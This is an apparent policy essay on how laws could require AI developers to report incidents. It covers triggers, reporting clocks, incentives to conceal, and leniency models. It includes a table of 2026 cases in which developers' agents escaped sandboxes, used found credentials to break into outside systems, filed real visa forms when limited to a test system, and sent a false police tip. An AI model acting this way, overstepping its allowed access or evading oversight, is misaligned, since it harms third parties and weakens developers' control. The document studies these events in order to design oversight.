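Suppose a bank's payment app fails for 30 hours in one country, with few clients affected and no other consequences. The incident is not major because it meets only the duration criterion. If repairs also cost €150,000, it would meet a second criterion and be major. The important exception to this two-criterion rule is malicious access to the firm's systems that could cause data loss, which is major, and therefore reportable, whatever the other numbers are.

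For AI, a drafter would have to change what the numbers measure. A bank reports on its own systems and can count its own clients and losses, but when a developer's agent breaks into another company, the victim has the records of what it lost. The developer's logs are more likely to show how many outside systems the agent entered, how many stolen credentials it used, and how long it ran before anyone stopped it. The drafter would also have to remove the word "malicious", or developers and regulators would argue about whether an AI model can have malice.

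The drafter would also need data. EU regulators had received reports of major payment incidents since 2018, seven years before DORA applied, so they had some idea of how many incidents a threshold would catch. No regulator has comparable records of incidents involving AI agents. A sensible first rule would therefore set low numerical thresholds, or none, and regulators would raise or add them once reports showed which events were unimportant.

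### Related events counted together

A trigger applied to each event separately is simple, but it misses small events that add up to a large one. Under DORA, incidents that are not major individually count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria. Firms must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest are exempt.

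A monthly check might have made somebody at OpenAI compare the alerts that its staff handled separately in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. That person might still have missed the connection. The word "apparent" helps because a firm doesn't have to prove a common cause before adding the incidents together.

Combining events gives the developer more to judge, because almost any two failures have different causes when described in enough detail. A company could avoid ever combining two events by saying that one agent exploited a software flaw and the other used a stolen password. Gomez and colleagues sort root causes into technical, capability and contextual ones, and use a different time window for each. For a first AI rule, it would be easier to combine events that involved the same model, the same compromised system or the same method, because a developer can check these without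 agreeing on what caused the events. Only the regulator could look for the same pattern at several companies.

### Models in training and testing

A trigger that covers only released models is easy to apply, because releases are public. But it would not have covered most of the attack on Hugging Face, which an unreleased model carried out. Arnold and Llerena expect this problem to grow. Developers often use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and the gap between those models and released ones may widen.

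A trigger that covers training and testing captures many more events, including some that developers provoke deliberately. A developer may run thousands of agents in a sandbox to see whether they misbehave. SB 53's deception category excludes tests designed to elicit the behaviour, but the developer then has to judge the purpose of its own test. A better criterion is whether the agent's actions had effects outside the test environment, which doesn't depend on anyone's intent.

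In its August 2026 request to extend SB 53 to this stage, OpenAI defined the incidents that developers should monitor for as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web. The word "could" seems to cover near misses. But the conduct must threaten both security controls and confidential information, so an agent that broke into a company's systems and deleted files without reading them might not qualify. Because a duty to monitor is not a duty to report, a legislature that adopted OpenAI's wording would still have to say what a developer must do when its monitoring finds an incident.

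Critics doubted OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of monitoring could become a "moat" that protects established companies from smaller rivals (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Governor Newsom that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider pointed out that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking, then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI was amused that OpenAI now claimed to have supported SB 53, but he welcomed OpenAI's request for regulation because many policymakers still don't realise that a model can be dangerous before its release.

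Kimura's objection is serious for a monitoring duty, since OpenAI says its new safeguards took substantial engineering work and computing power. It applies much less to a duty to report, in a few lines, an event the company already knows about. A legislature could also limit the monitoring duty to large frontier developers, as SB 53 already does with safety frameworks. Kimura himself thinks the request may both help OpenAI and be necessary.

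There is a good reason to adopt the two duties together. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company gains by doing fewer of them. Monitoring creates the same problem, because a developer that watches its agents closely will find more to report than one that doesn't, unless the law sets a minimum for both.

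### When the clock starts

Suppose an engineer sees a log entry on Monday suggesting that an agent logged in to an outside server. On Wednesday she matches the server's address to a real company. The following Tuesday, the company confirms the break-in. A reporting clock that starts at suspicion begins on Monday, one that requires reasonable belief probably begins on Wednesday, and one that requires knowledge may not begin until the company confirms the break-in the following Tuesday.

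A knowledge trigger produces the fewest false alarms but gives the most control over timing to the developer, which decides how fast to investigate. Reasonable belief, the standard in New York and Illinois, reduces that control but leaves room to dispute when the facts were sufficient. Suspicion leaves the least room for dispute but produces the most reports of events that turn out not to be incidents. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a US bill that would cover "known or suspected" material incidents affecting the security of Pentagon suppliers' models. The bill's 72-hour deadline applies to matters that pose an acute national security risk.

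The wording should also specify whose suspicion counts. If it must be a senior manager's, the reporting period doesn't start when an alert gets no further than the on-call engineer. Specifying "any employee or contractor" closes that gap, but the company then has to train many people to recognise a reportable event.

None of these clocks helps if nobody notices the event. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Starting the clock at suspicion would have brought that report forward by only a few days, while better monitoring might have brought it forward by two months.

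### A short notice, then a full report

If a firm must file a single complete report, the report will be either late or poor. Reporting in stages lets the regulator hear early and get the details later. Under DORA, a firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The 24-hour limit prevents the firm from gaining much time by delaying the classification. The firm must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report.

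A first notice about an AI incident needs only the date, the model, what it did and whether it is still doing it. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that the Hugging Face disclosures had not yet answered, which would make a good outline for a full report. They asked how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, which safeguards were off, how long detection took, whether anything similar had happened before, and what would change before testing resumed.

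If the second, full report is optional, as under SB 53, the developer may never file it. The law could set a fixed date for that report and let the regulator waive it for minor events. The developer would then have no say in whether its incident deserves a closer look.

### What legislators have done since July

California has not yet rewritten its trigger. OpenAI's request arrived in the last days of the legislative session, and the November proposals from the governor's expert panel are not binding and need the Legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

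Several politicians have promised bills. At an October hearing on SB 53, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said legislators would introduce a "comprehensive" package as soon as they returned (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). State Senator Josh Becker's planned Frontier AI Safety Act may not affect incident reporting, since it seems to be about spending on safety research and independent checks of it (KALW, *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, 2026).

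Among bills in Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which predates the breach, has the broadest list of reportable events. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, it would cover attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of weights, and evidence of certain dangerous capabilities, even if no harm occurred. Developers would have seven days from discovery to file a first report, which they would add to later. Because the list includes capabilities as well as events, a strong result on a capability test could be reportable even if the model had done nothing wrong.

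The FRONTIER Act was introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It belongs to a package that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of one of the package's authors. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September. S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

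Federal agencies moved faster, but only with voluntary guidance. In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published guidance that defines a "super intelligence control incident". This is an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and thereby compromises the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. Hoefer notes that such an event counts even if it affects no one outside the developer. The guidance also defines near misses and gives companies channels for reporting them. The incident definition would easily cover the Hugging Face breach, but a legislator who copied it into a binding law would have to decide what "significant" means.

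### A trigger for unauthorised access

To see how the choices work together, suppose a legislator wants developers to report when their models break into other people's systems. A first draft might read:

> A developer must report to the regulator within 72 hours if one of its models gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer system.

Now take three invented events:

- **Freight.** An agent comparing shipping prices guesses a password, enters a shipping company's server and copies its customer list.
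- **Weather.** During a training run, an agent finds a key to a paid weather service in somebody's public code and uses it to download forecasts.
- **Recipes.** An agent collecting recipes reads three public web pages that the site's owner has asked automated programs to skip.

The freight event is clearly reportable. Whether the weather event is reportable depends on what "unauthorised" means, because the developer could argue that anyone was free to use a key posted in public. The recipe event should not be reportable, but a cautious lawyer might report it because the owner asked programs to stay away. Agents could cause events like this thousands of times a day. The draft also leaves unclear when the 72 hours start and whether training counts.

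A second draft replaces "unauthorised access" with acts that a developer can look for in its logs:

> A developer must send the regulator a short notice within 72 hours after any employee or contractor has reason to suspect that a model the developer was running, including in training or testing, did any of the following to an outside computer system without its owner's permission: (1) logged in or obtained data with a credential that nobody had supplied for the task; (2) got past a technical control that blocks entry; or (3) ran its own code there, or altered or deleted existing data. The developer may report later events that involve the same model and method by updating the first notice.

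| Event | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Freight | Reportable | Reportable |
| Weather | Arguable | Reportable |
| Recipes | Arguable | Not reportable |

The developer still has to judge whether it had permission, but a company that hires a developer to test its security can give permission in writing.

The second draft would have required a notice about the Hugging Face breach by 23 July, three days after OpenAI made the connection. It would not have covered the earlier takeover of OpenAI's own software store, because the store was not an outside system. A legislator who wanted notice of that takeover too would need to add a second trigger for the developer's own systems.

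The other gap is an incident that Hoefer describes, in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and it filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. It needed no stolen password and altered no existing record, so none of the three acts fits. A fourth would cover it:

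> 4. submitted information to a live system when its instructions limited it to a test system.

The trigger still leaves out agents that customers run, because a developer can't know which systems each customer has permission to enter. It also leaves out failed attempts, such as an agent trying 500 passwords without success. A regulator would want to know if such attempts were becoming common, so developers could report their number in a periodic summary.

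### The cost of over-reporting

The second draft would produce far more reports than SB 53 does, and a regulator can receive too many. American bank reporting has had this problem for decades. Banks must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves money laundering or certain other crimes. A bank can be fined heavily for failing to report one, whereas an unnecessary report takes only staff time. In Előd Takáts's model (*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, 2011), rising fines lead banks to report transactions that are less suspicious, which makes it harder for investigators to pick out the important ones. He found American data consistent with the model.

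The Bank Policy Institute, a trade association, surveyed 19 banks in 2018. In the previous year, they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 of these reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4%. That figure may understate the reports' value, because the association wanted lighter rules and a report can help an investigator who finds it in a database years later. Even so, the banks did a great deal of work for the number of inquiries that followed.

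Britain had a milder version of the problem when the EU's data protection rules took effect in May 2018. Companies had 72 hours to report many breaches of personal data and faced large fines if they did not. That September, the deputy information commissioner said his office was getting about 500 calls a week on its reporting line, and that roughly a third of the callers decided, after talking to staff, that their breach did not need reporting. The phone line was a cheap way to prevent unnecessary reports, and an AI regulator with only a few companies to supervise could easily offer one.

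AI developers are unlikely to send a regulator as many reports as banks do. When Newsom published the panel's proposals, his office referred to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, according to Random Lengths News. A regulator could read dozens of short notices, or even several hundred. But the number of minor events is unknown, and it will grow as companies run more agents.

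The banks' experience is mainly a warning against combining a vague standard with a penalty for reporting too little. A nervous company would report the recipe pages to be safe under the first draft above, but under the second its lawyers could see that no listed act had occurred. Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report, but a fee would discourage the small notices that an AI regulator most needs in the early years. After the first year, the regulator would do better to publish how many notices of each kind led it to ask a question, and to move the kinds that never did into the periodic summary.

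## Why developers report or stay silent

Even when a trigger is clear, someone at the company still has to file the report. Some people will file because the law requires it or because they think it is right, and others because the incident might be discovered anyway. To see how much fear of discovery alone would motivate reporting, suppose a developer cares only about cost.

### The cost of reporting and the cost of silence

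The developer knows that a reportable event has happened. Reporting it costs R, which covers staff time, bad publicity, lost customers and any lawsuits that follow. Staying silent costs nothing unless somebody finds out, which happens with probability q. The developer then pays a fine F for failing to report and suffers other losses D, which include bad publicity and lawsuits over the event itself, plus any further losses caused by the concealment.

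The expected cost of silence is q × (F + D). The developer reports if this is at least as large as R, which means:

q ≥ R / (F + D)

The figures below are invented, except that $1 million is California's maximum fine for one missing report.

| Situation | R | F | D | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and being found out do equal damage | $50m | $1m | $50m | 98% |
| Concealment doubles the damage | $50m | $1m | $100m | About 50% |
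| The report is confidential | $2m | $1m | $50m | About 4% |
| The fine is much larger | $50m | $300m | $50m | About 14% |

In the first row, the developer reports only if its chance of being found out is above 98%. The fine has little effect, since abolishing it would raise that threshold only to 100%. A fine of $300 million, or 3% of turnover for a company that turns over $10 billion a year, would have a large effect.

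Confidentiality has an even larger effect, but only if the developer trusts that it will hold. California's confidential reports can still reach other agencies, and Illinois's go straight to an Attorney General who might sue over what they describe. A cautious lawyer could therefore estimate R to be much closer to $50 million than to $2 million.

The chance of discovery also varies with the type of event. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, that company has its own logs and good reason to complain. If a model deceives its own developer, no one outside the developer may ever see the evidence. By this reasoning, developers have the least reason to report the events in California's deception category.

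### What the cost model leaves out

The model treats a company as one person with one set of interests. But an engineer who read the logs may disagree with the executive who decides not to report, and may later leave or talk to a journalist. The chance of discovery therefore rises with the number of employees who know. Many people also obey reporting laws without calculating whether it benefits them.

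The model also assumes that the developer knows the event is reportable. If its lawyers think a court would probably rule that it isn't, the expected fine falls. D may fall too, because the public is likely to judge an arguable reading of the law less harshly than a cover-up. Vague wording in a trigger therefore weakens the incentive to report and makes honest mistakes more common.

A developer can also wait and report when discovery looks likely. Some of the incidents of 2026 became known only months after they happened. Reporting may bring benefits that the model doesn't include, such as help from the government or a reputation for candour.

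OpenAI's disclosure of its part in the Hugging Face breach is consistent with the model. The chance of discovery was high because Hugging Face might soon have traced the attack itself. But OpenAI might have disclosed its part even if discovery had been unlikely, and the case is weak evidence of what any developer would do about an event that no outsider could trace.

### What an outsider can infer from silence

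A regulator sees the reports but not the decisions behind them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer has a reportable event in a given quarter. It detects 80% of such events and reports half of those it detects. In 1,000 such quarters, we would expect:

| What happened | Quarters | Report filed? |
|---|---|---|
| No reportable event | 700 | No |
| An event the developer did not detect | 60 | No |
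| An event the developer detected but did not report | 120 | No |
| An event the developer detected and reported | 120 | Yes |

The regulator receives no report in 880 of the quarters. An event occurred in 180 of them, or about 20%, and the developer withheld a report in 120, or about 14%. The regulator would have put the chance of an event at 30% before the quarter began, so silence is only mildly reassuring. If the developer reported everything it detected, the chance of an event in a silent quarter would be only about 8%.

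If the developer instead monitors its models less and detects only 40% of events, silence leaves about a 26% chance that an event occurred, but only about a 6% chance that the developer withheld a report. Because the developer knows about fewer events, it is less likely to have withheld a report, but relying on it is more dangerous. A regulator that looked only for withheld reports would have no reason to object to the reduced monitoring.

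No one has measured how often AI developers detect and report incidents, but there are figures for American hospitals. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, examined a sample of cases in which patients came to harm. The hospitals' own surveillance missed more than half of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Of the 94 events that hospitals did capture, 15 met federal or state reporting requirements, and the hospitals reported five of those. Fifteen is a small number, but with detection and reporting rates this low, I would not find a lack of reports reassuring.

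When hospitals chose not to investigate an event, they often said that it was not preventable, that they already knew the cause and had fixed it, or that it was a known risk of the treatment. An AI developer could say much the same about an agent that escaped through a misconfigured sandbox.

### Why silence does not give a developer away

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets, where a seller knows more about its product than buyers do. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that buyers can infer low quality from a seller's silence. Suppose products vary in quality from 0 to 100, and each seller can either prove its product's quality or say nothing. If buyers assume that silent sellers are average, at 50, every seller above 50 gains by proving its quality. The remaining silent sellers then average 25, so those above 25 prove their quality too. This continues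 until only the worst sellers are silent, and buyers correctly assume that a silent seller's product is of the lowest quality.

The argument assumes buyers know that the seller has the information. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed his model in 1988. If some sellers don't know their product's quality and can't prove their ignorance, a seller with bad news can stay silent and pass as one of them. The more certain buyers are that a seller is informed, the worse the news has to be for the seller to gain by hiding it. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and there is a 50% chance that a seller is informed, informed sellers stay silent when their quality is below about 41. If the chance is 90%, they stay silent below about 24, and if it is 99%, below about 9.

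An AI developer can hide in the same way, because a regulator cannot tell whether the developer detected anything. A developer that had no incidents also can't prove this without opening its records. Unlike the good sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's argument, good developers therefore cannot easily distinguish themselves from silent ones.

A law could reduce both problems by requiring every developer to file a report at fixed intervals. A developer that found no reportable event would still have to say so and describe what it checked. A developer that wanted to hide an event would then have to lie in a signed document. The regulator would also learn from the report how hard the developer had looked.

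### Lower penalties for those who report

A regulator can also encourage reporting by reducing the penalty for those who report. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the reduction should be. In their basic model, an authority examines people with probability p and imposes a sanction s on anyone it finds to have committed a harmful act. Someone who confesses receives a smaller sanction r and is not examined. A person who cares only about minimizing the expected sanction confesses if r is no more than p × s.

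Suppose the authority examines 10% of firms and fines violators $10 million. A violator expects to pay $1 million on average, so it will confess if the fine for confessing is $1 million or slightly less. This doesn't make violations more attractive, because the expected fine is about the same. But the authority no longer has to examine firms that have confessed. If 20 of 100 firms are violators, the authority examines 8 firms instead of 10 and learns about all 20 violations.

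The discount in this example is 90%, and it has to be larger when the authority is less likely to catch a violator. Kaplow and Shavell therefore argue that the reduction for confessing should be smaller the more evidence the police already have. For an AI incident, the discount would shrink once the victim had published its findings.

They give several reasons why people stay silent. They think the discount is often too small. People may underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, or not realise that they have broken a rule, and some have good reason to think that nobody will catch them. Handling reports also costs money, so it may not be worth collecting them for very minor harms.

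The argument is harder to apply to AI because the authority in the model controls both sanctions, whereas an AI regulator controls only a small part of R and cannot stop customers leaving or victims suing. American AI laws also impose no fine merely for having an incident. If a report revealed that a developer had breached its own safety framework, the regulator could offer leniency, but for most incidents it has little penalty to reduce, so confidentiality would probably do more to encourage reporting.

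### Environmental leniency

The best evidence on leniency comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Since 1995, its Audit Policy has reduced fines for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. A company can avoid the entire punitive part of a fine if it discovers the violation through systematic auditing, reports it within the deadline (21 days under the revised policy of 2000) and meets the other conditions. It may still have to pay back any money it saved by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

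Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared facilities that had disclosed violations with similar facilities that had not, matching them by industry and by their record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. Of the 19,986 facilities in the sample, 688 had disclosed. After disclosure, accidental and other abnormal releases of toxic chemicals fell by 20% relative to the comparison group, and inspections fell by 17%.

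The improvement was concentrated in facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23%. Facilities with recent violations had no statistically significant improvement, and regulators did not inspect them less. Leniency may work best for companies that were already fairly careful. The comparison also can't rule out that managers who chose to disclose were planning to improve anyway. Toffel and Short's 2011 version, published under the same main title, also found that disclosing firms improved their compliance and environmental performance.

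Disclosing a violation can hurt a company even under a lenient policy. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat disclosures as a red flag, though inspectors disagreed about whether disclosures made them more suspicious. AI regulators also lack one of the EPA's rewards for disclosure, fewer inspections. California can't offer this to cooperative developers because it doesn't routinely inspect incident records.

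Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that the violations companies disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy were mostly failures to report or keep records. These made up 91.5% of disclosed violations, compared with 17% of those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The EPA had pointed to the number of disclosures as evidence of success, but in one batch of 600 violations that it highlighted, 511 concerned a telephone company's failure to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

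The comparison is a little unfair because the policy excluded the most harmful violations. But an AI regulator could repeat the EPA's mistake if it counted reports without assessing how serious the incidents were. A developer might report dozens of trivial events and withhold the only serious one.

Limited leniency can work better than broad leniency. Guerrero and Innes studied American state laws that protect companies that audit themselves. Limited immunity, and rules that kept audit documents out of court, tended to reduce toxic pollution, but sweeping immunity increased it because companies had less reason to prevent violations.

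Enforcement also seems to affect whether companies disclose. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008) examined this question, and Toffel and Short summarise earlier research as showing that facilities under greater scrutiny were more likely to disclose. Other researchers have found no such effect. *Virtue or Else*, in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, describes later findings that surveillance does more than threats to make firms keep their promises to police themselves.

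### Confidential reports from pilots

Aviation offers an example of confidentiality combined with limited immunity. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance and their airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

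The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned.

A pilot who reports a violation within 10 days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The protection covers only inadvertent violations, not crimes or accidents, and a pilot is ineligible if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. Authorities therefore learn about near misses through this system, in addition to the accidents that must be reported.

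Pilots use the system heavily, but that does not show how much safer it has made flying. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by Congress's audit agency that the FAA and NASA had no formal national program to evaluate the system's effectiveness.

Anonymity would also be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Removing a name can protect a pilot who reports because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so readers could often guess the company from a description of the incident. A confidential reporting system for AI would have to restrict who reads the full reports and publish only general lessons. It might work better for individual engineers, whose names would be easier to hide than their employer's.

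### India's penalty-free proposals

India has considered a similar approach for AI. In January 2025, a government subcommittee proposed a national database of AI incidents that would focus on reducing harm rather than finding fault, and advised against using it at first to penalise those who report. The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published that November, also called for a national incident database.

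Such a promise removes one deterrent to reporting, but a voluntary system also doesn't fine companies for staying silent. In the cost model, a company that expects reporting an incident to do as much damage as having it discovered would then report only if discovery were certain. India's proposal therefore depends on keeping reports confidential, or on companies valuing the lessons they get in return. The promise also cannot cancel duties under other laws. Since 2022, India's computer emergency agency has required organisations to report many cybersecurity incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours.

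### The incentive not to look

Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that Kaplow and Shavell's model assumes violators know what they have done. Often a company has to search for its own violations. One oil company had to monitor 140,000 points at its Texas facilities for leaks and organise the resulting measurements, which numbered at least 4 million.

When a company audits itself, it creates evidence that others can use against it. An unhappy employee can leak the evidence, and a court can demand it. In several well-known American cases, companies received large fines after reporting emissions that regulators might never have found. Pfaff and Sanchirico explain that companies may therefore audit themselves less often and less earnestly.

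AI developers can face the same incentive. Suppose monitoring costs $5 million a year, a reportable event has a 30% chance of happening, and monitoring would detect it 80% of the time. A developer that monitors reports whatever it finds. One that doesn't monitor loses $50 million if outsiders discover the event, but pays no fine, because it didn't know of an incident to report.

If each report costs $50 million, not monitoring is cheaper for a developer even when outsiders are certain to discover every event. If confidentiality cuts the cost of a report to $2 million, monitoring becomes cheaper only when the chance of outside discovery is above about 46%. At that cost, a developer that already knows of an event has reason to report it when the chance of discovery is only 4%. Confidentiality therefore encourages developers to report known events much more than it encourages them to monitor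 for new ones.

These calculations leave out the main reasons developers monitor their models, which are to stop damage and to find faults before customers do. Those benefits may well outweigh the incentive not to look for incidents. But they give developers no particular reason to look for events that would be embarrassing to report and that they could ignore with little consequence.

### Why a reporting duty may need a monitoring duty

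A monitoring duty, which OpenAI itself has proposed for unreleased models, would give developers an incentive to look for incidents. It is also easier to enforce than a reporting duty in one respect. Before anything goes wrong, a regulator can check whether a developer keeps logs and has staff to read the alerts, but it can look for a withheld report only after an event.

In the example above, suppose outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering an event. If reports are confidential, an expected penalty of about $3 million for failing to monitor would make monitoring cheaper than not monitoring. Without confidentiality, the penalty would have to be about $15 million. Confidentiality and penalties therefore work better together, although even $3 million is three times California's current maximum for a single violation.

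The EPA's Audit Policy gives no discount for violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. An AI law that combined required monitoring with leniency would need to leave out that condition, because otherwise developers would get no reward for reporting most of what the monitoring found.

The duty should also cover only what a developer can observe. Gomez and colleagues stress that this often excludes harm outside the developer's own systems, so requiring it to monitor for injuries would produce little information. A rule about its models' actions would produce more, because the developer has a better chance of detecting them.

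## How the incidents of 2026 became known

A duty to monitor models is useful only if developers notice dangerous actions quickly and tell somebody, and in 2026 they often did neither. Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that AI companies disclosed many of their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

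### Nine cases and their dates

The table lists cases in which a developer's agent used an outside system without permission. All dates are in 2026. A dash means there is no firm date. An asterisk marks a date that is less well supported than the others and needs checking against the companies' own statements.

| Case | Happened | Developer learned | Affected party learned | Public learned | Who disclosed it first | Did SB 53 require a report? |
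|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic | Probably not |
| Google's Gemini reaches an outside system | May* | – | – | September* | A newspaper; Google then confirmed it* | Probably not |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | – | – | September | Reuters | Probably not |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | August* | 10 September* | 23 September | Press reports | Probably not |
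| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 13 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face | Arguable |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | 12 October | Press, citing officials | Probably not |
| Meta model enters an outside organisation's systems | – | – | – | 5 August* | Meta | Probably not |
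| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | – | By 25 September | OpenAI | Probably not |
| Anthropic model gets past a paywall on Georgia's vote data | – | – | – | 25 October | Press reports | Probably not |

Anthropic's Claude models breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had misconfigured. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported that the tests dated back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, also released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, so the count of three organisations may understate how many people the tests affected. Mission Local describes the German case, which Reuters had uncovered.

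The press dates for the Australian, Philadelphia and Georgia cases come from footnotes in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that four advocacy groups brought against five AI companies on 12 November. Hoefer gives the dates when Anthropic noticed the Philadelphia tip and told the police. The table omits an attack on the University of New Mexico's digital library because the lawsuit describes it only as an attempt.

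The record of even the best-documented incident is incomplete. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general quoted a source saying that OpenAI's agent had also used logins it found online to get into four other, unnamed services.

### Whether an AI law required a report

Of the three American laws, only California's SB 53 was in force when these events happened. Its three harm categories probably do not apply, because no one has reported an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale in any of the nine cases. The public knows too little about most of the cases other than Hugging Face to rule out the remaining category, deception, so the conclusion that SB 53 probably did not require them to be reported is provisional. Mission Local says more definitely that the law did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German incidents.

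The EU's Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks, might have covered more of them, at least for companies that signed it. If OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion on 31 August, a report would have been due by 5 September, five days before it told the Australian government. The same doubts about unreleased models and the category's legal force would apply.

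However, a European report would not have gone to Australia. Under reporting duties of this kind, developers report to the authority that regulates them, which may be on a different continent from the victim. SB 53 has a similar gap, because it requires a developer to report an incident to the state but not to the organisation whose systems its model entered.

### How long each case took

Where only the month is known, the next table gives the shortest and longest possible delays. It treats "late September" as the 21st to the 30th and "early October" as the 1st to the 10th. The table leaves out the Meta and Georgia cases because neither has a firm starting date.

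| Case | Days until the developer learned | Days until the affected party learned | Days until the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside chatbot | Under 1 | – | 5 at most |
| Hugging Face | 9 | 2 at most | 5 (the attack); 10 (OpenAI's role) |
| Philadelphia tip | 52–91 | 62–101 | 73–103 |
| Australian portal | 32–91 | 72–101 | 85–114 |
| Anthropic's three organisations | – | – | 91–120, from the earliest tests |
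| Gemini | – | – | 93–152 |
| German website | – | – | 93–152 |

In the two quickest cases, monitoring raised an alarm during the incident. The other five took about two and a half to five months to reach the public. Seven cases are too few for a reliable average, but the gap between the two groups is large, and most of the uncertain dates could be off by a few weeks without closing it.

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems within two days and, three days after the attack ended, published what it knew. But it is a technology company with security staff, and other victims may be less able to detect an attack. If the dates for the Australian portal are right, more than two months passed before the government heard from OpenAI, which suggests that the government's own monitoring had not identified the intruder.

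A developer can detect an incident just as quickly if it monitors the right activity. On 20 September, OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent in a training run had escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the state's allegations in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. A reporting clock would have started almost immediately, while the incident was still happening.

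Reviewing old logs is much slower. It can find events that live monitoring missed, but only if a company decides to look. The Hugging Face breach seems to have prompted many companies to do so. Anthropic disclosed its three cases nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint cites reports that several companies were by then investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of possible incidents. If Hugging Face's systems had not been well monitored, several of the other incidents in the table might still be unknown.

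Journalists were the first to disclose the German case and apparently the Gemini one. Reporters normally can't see a developer's logs, so someone who knew about the event, such as an employee, a victim or a researcher, probably had to tell them. Press coverage is therefore an unpredictable substitute for an incident report. Either company might still have disclosed its case later, since it may have been investigating or preparing a statement.

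Government investigators were not the first to disclose any of the nine cases. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). About seven weeks later, the state had a company-wide total of incidents, which none of the other routes had produced, but it still lacked details of most of them.

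### What the table cannot contain

The table covers only disclosed incidents, so it leaves out those that nobody detected and those that a developer found but kept to itself. The true delays may be much longer than the ones listed, because an incident that is never disclosed has no end date to count to.

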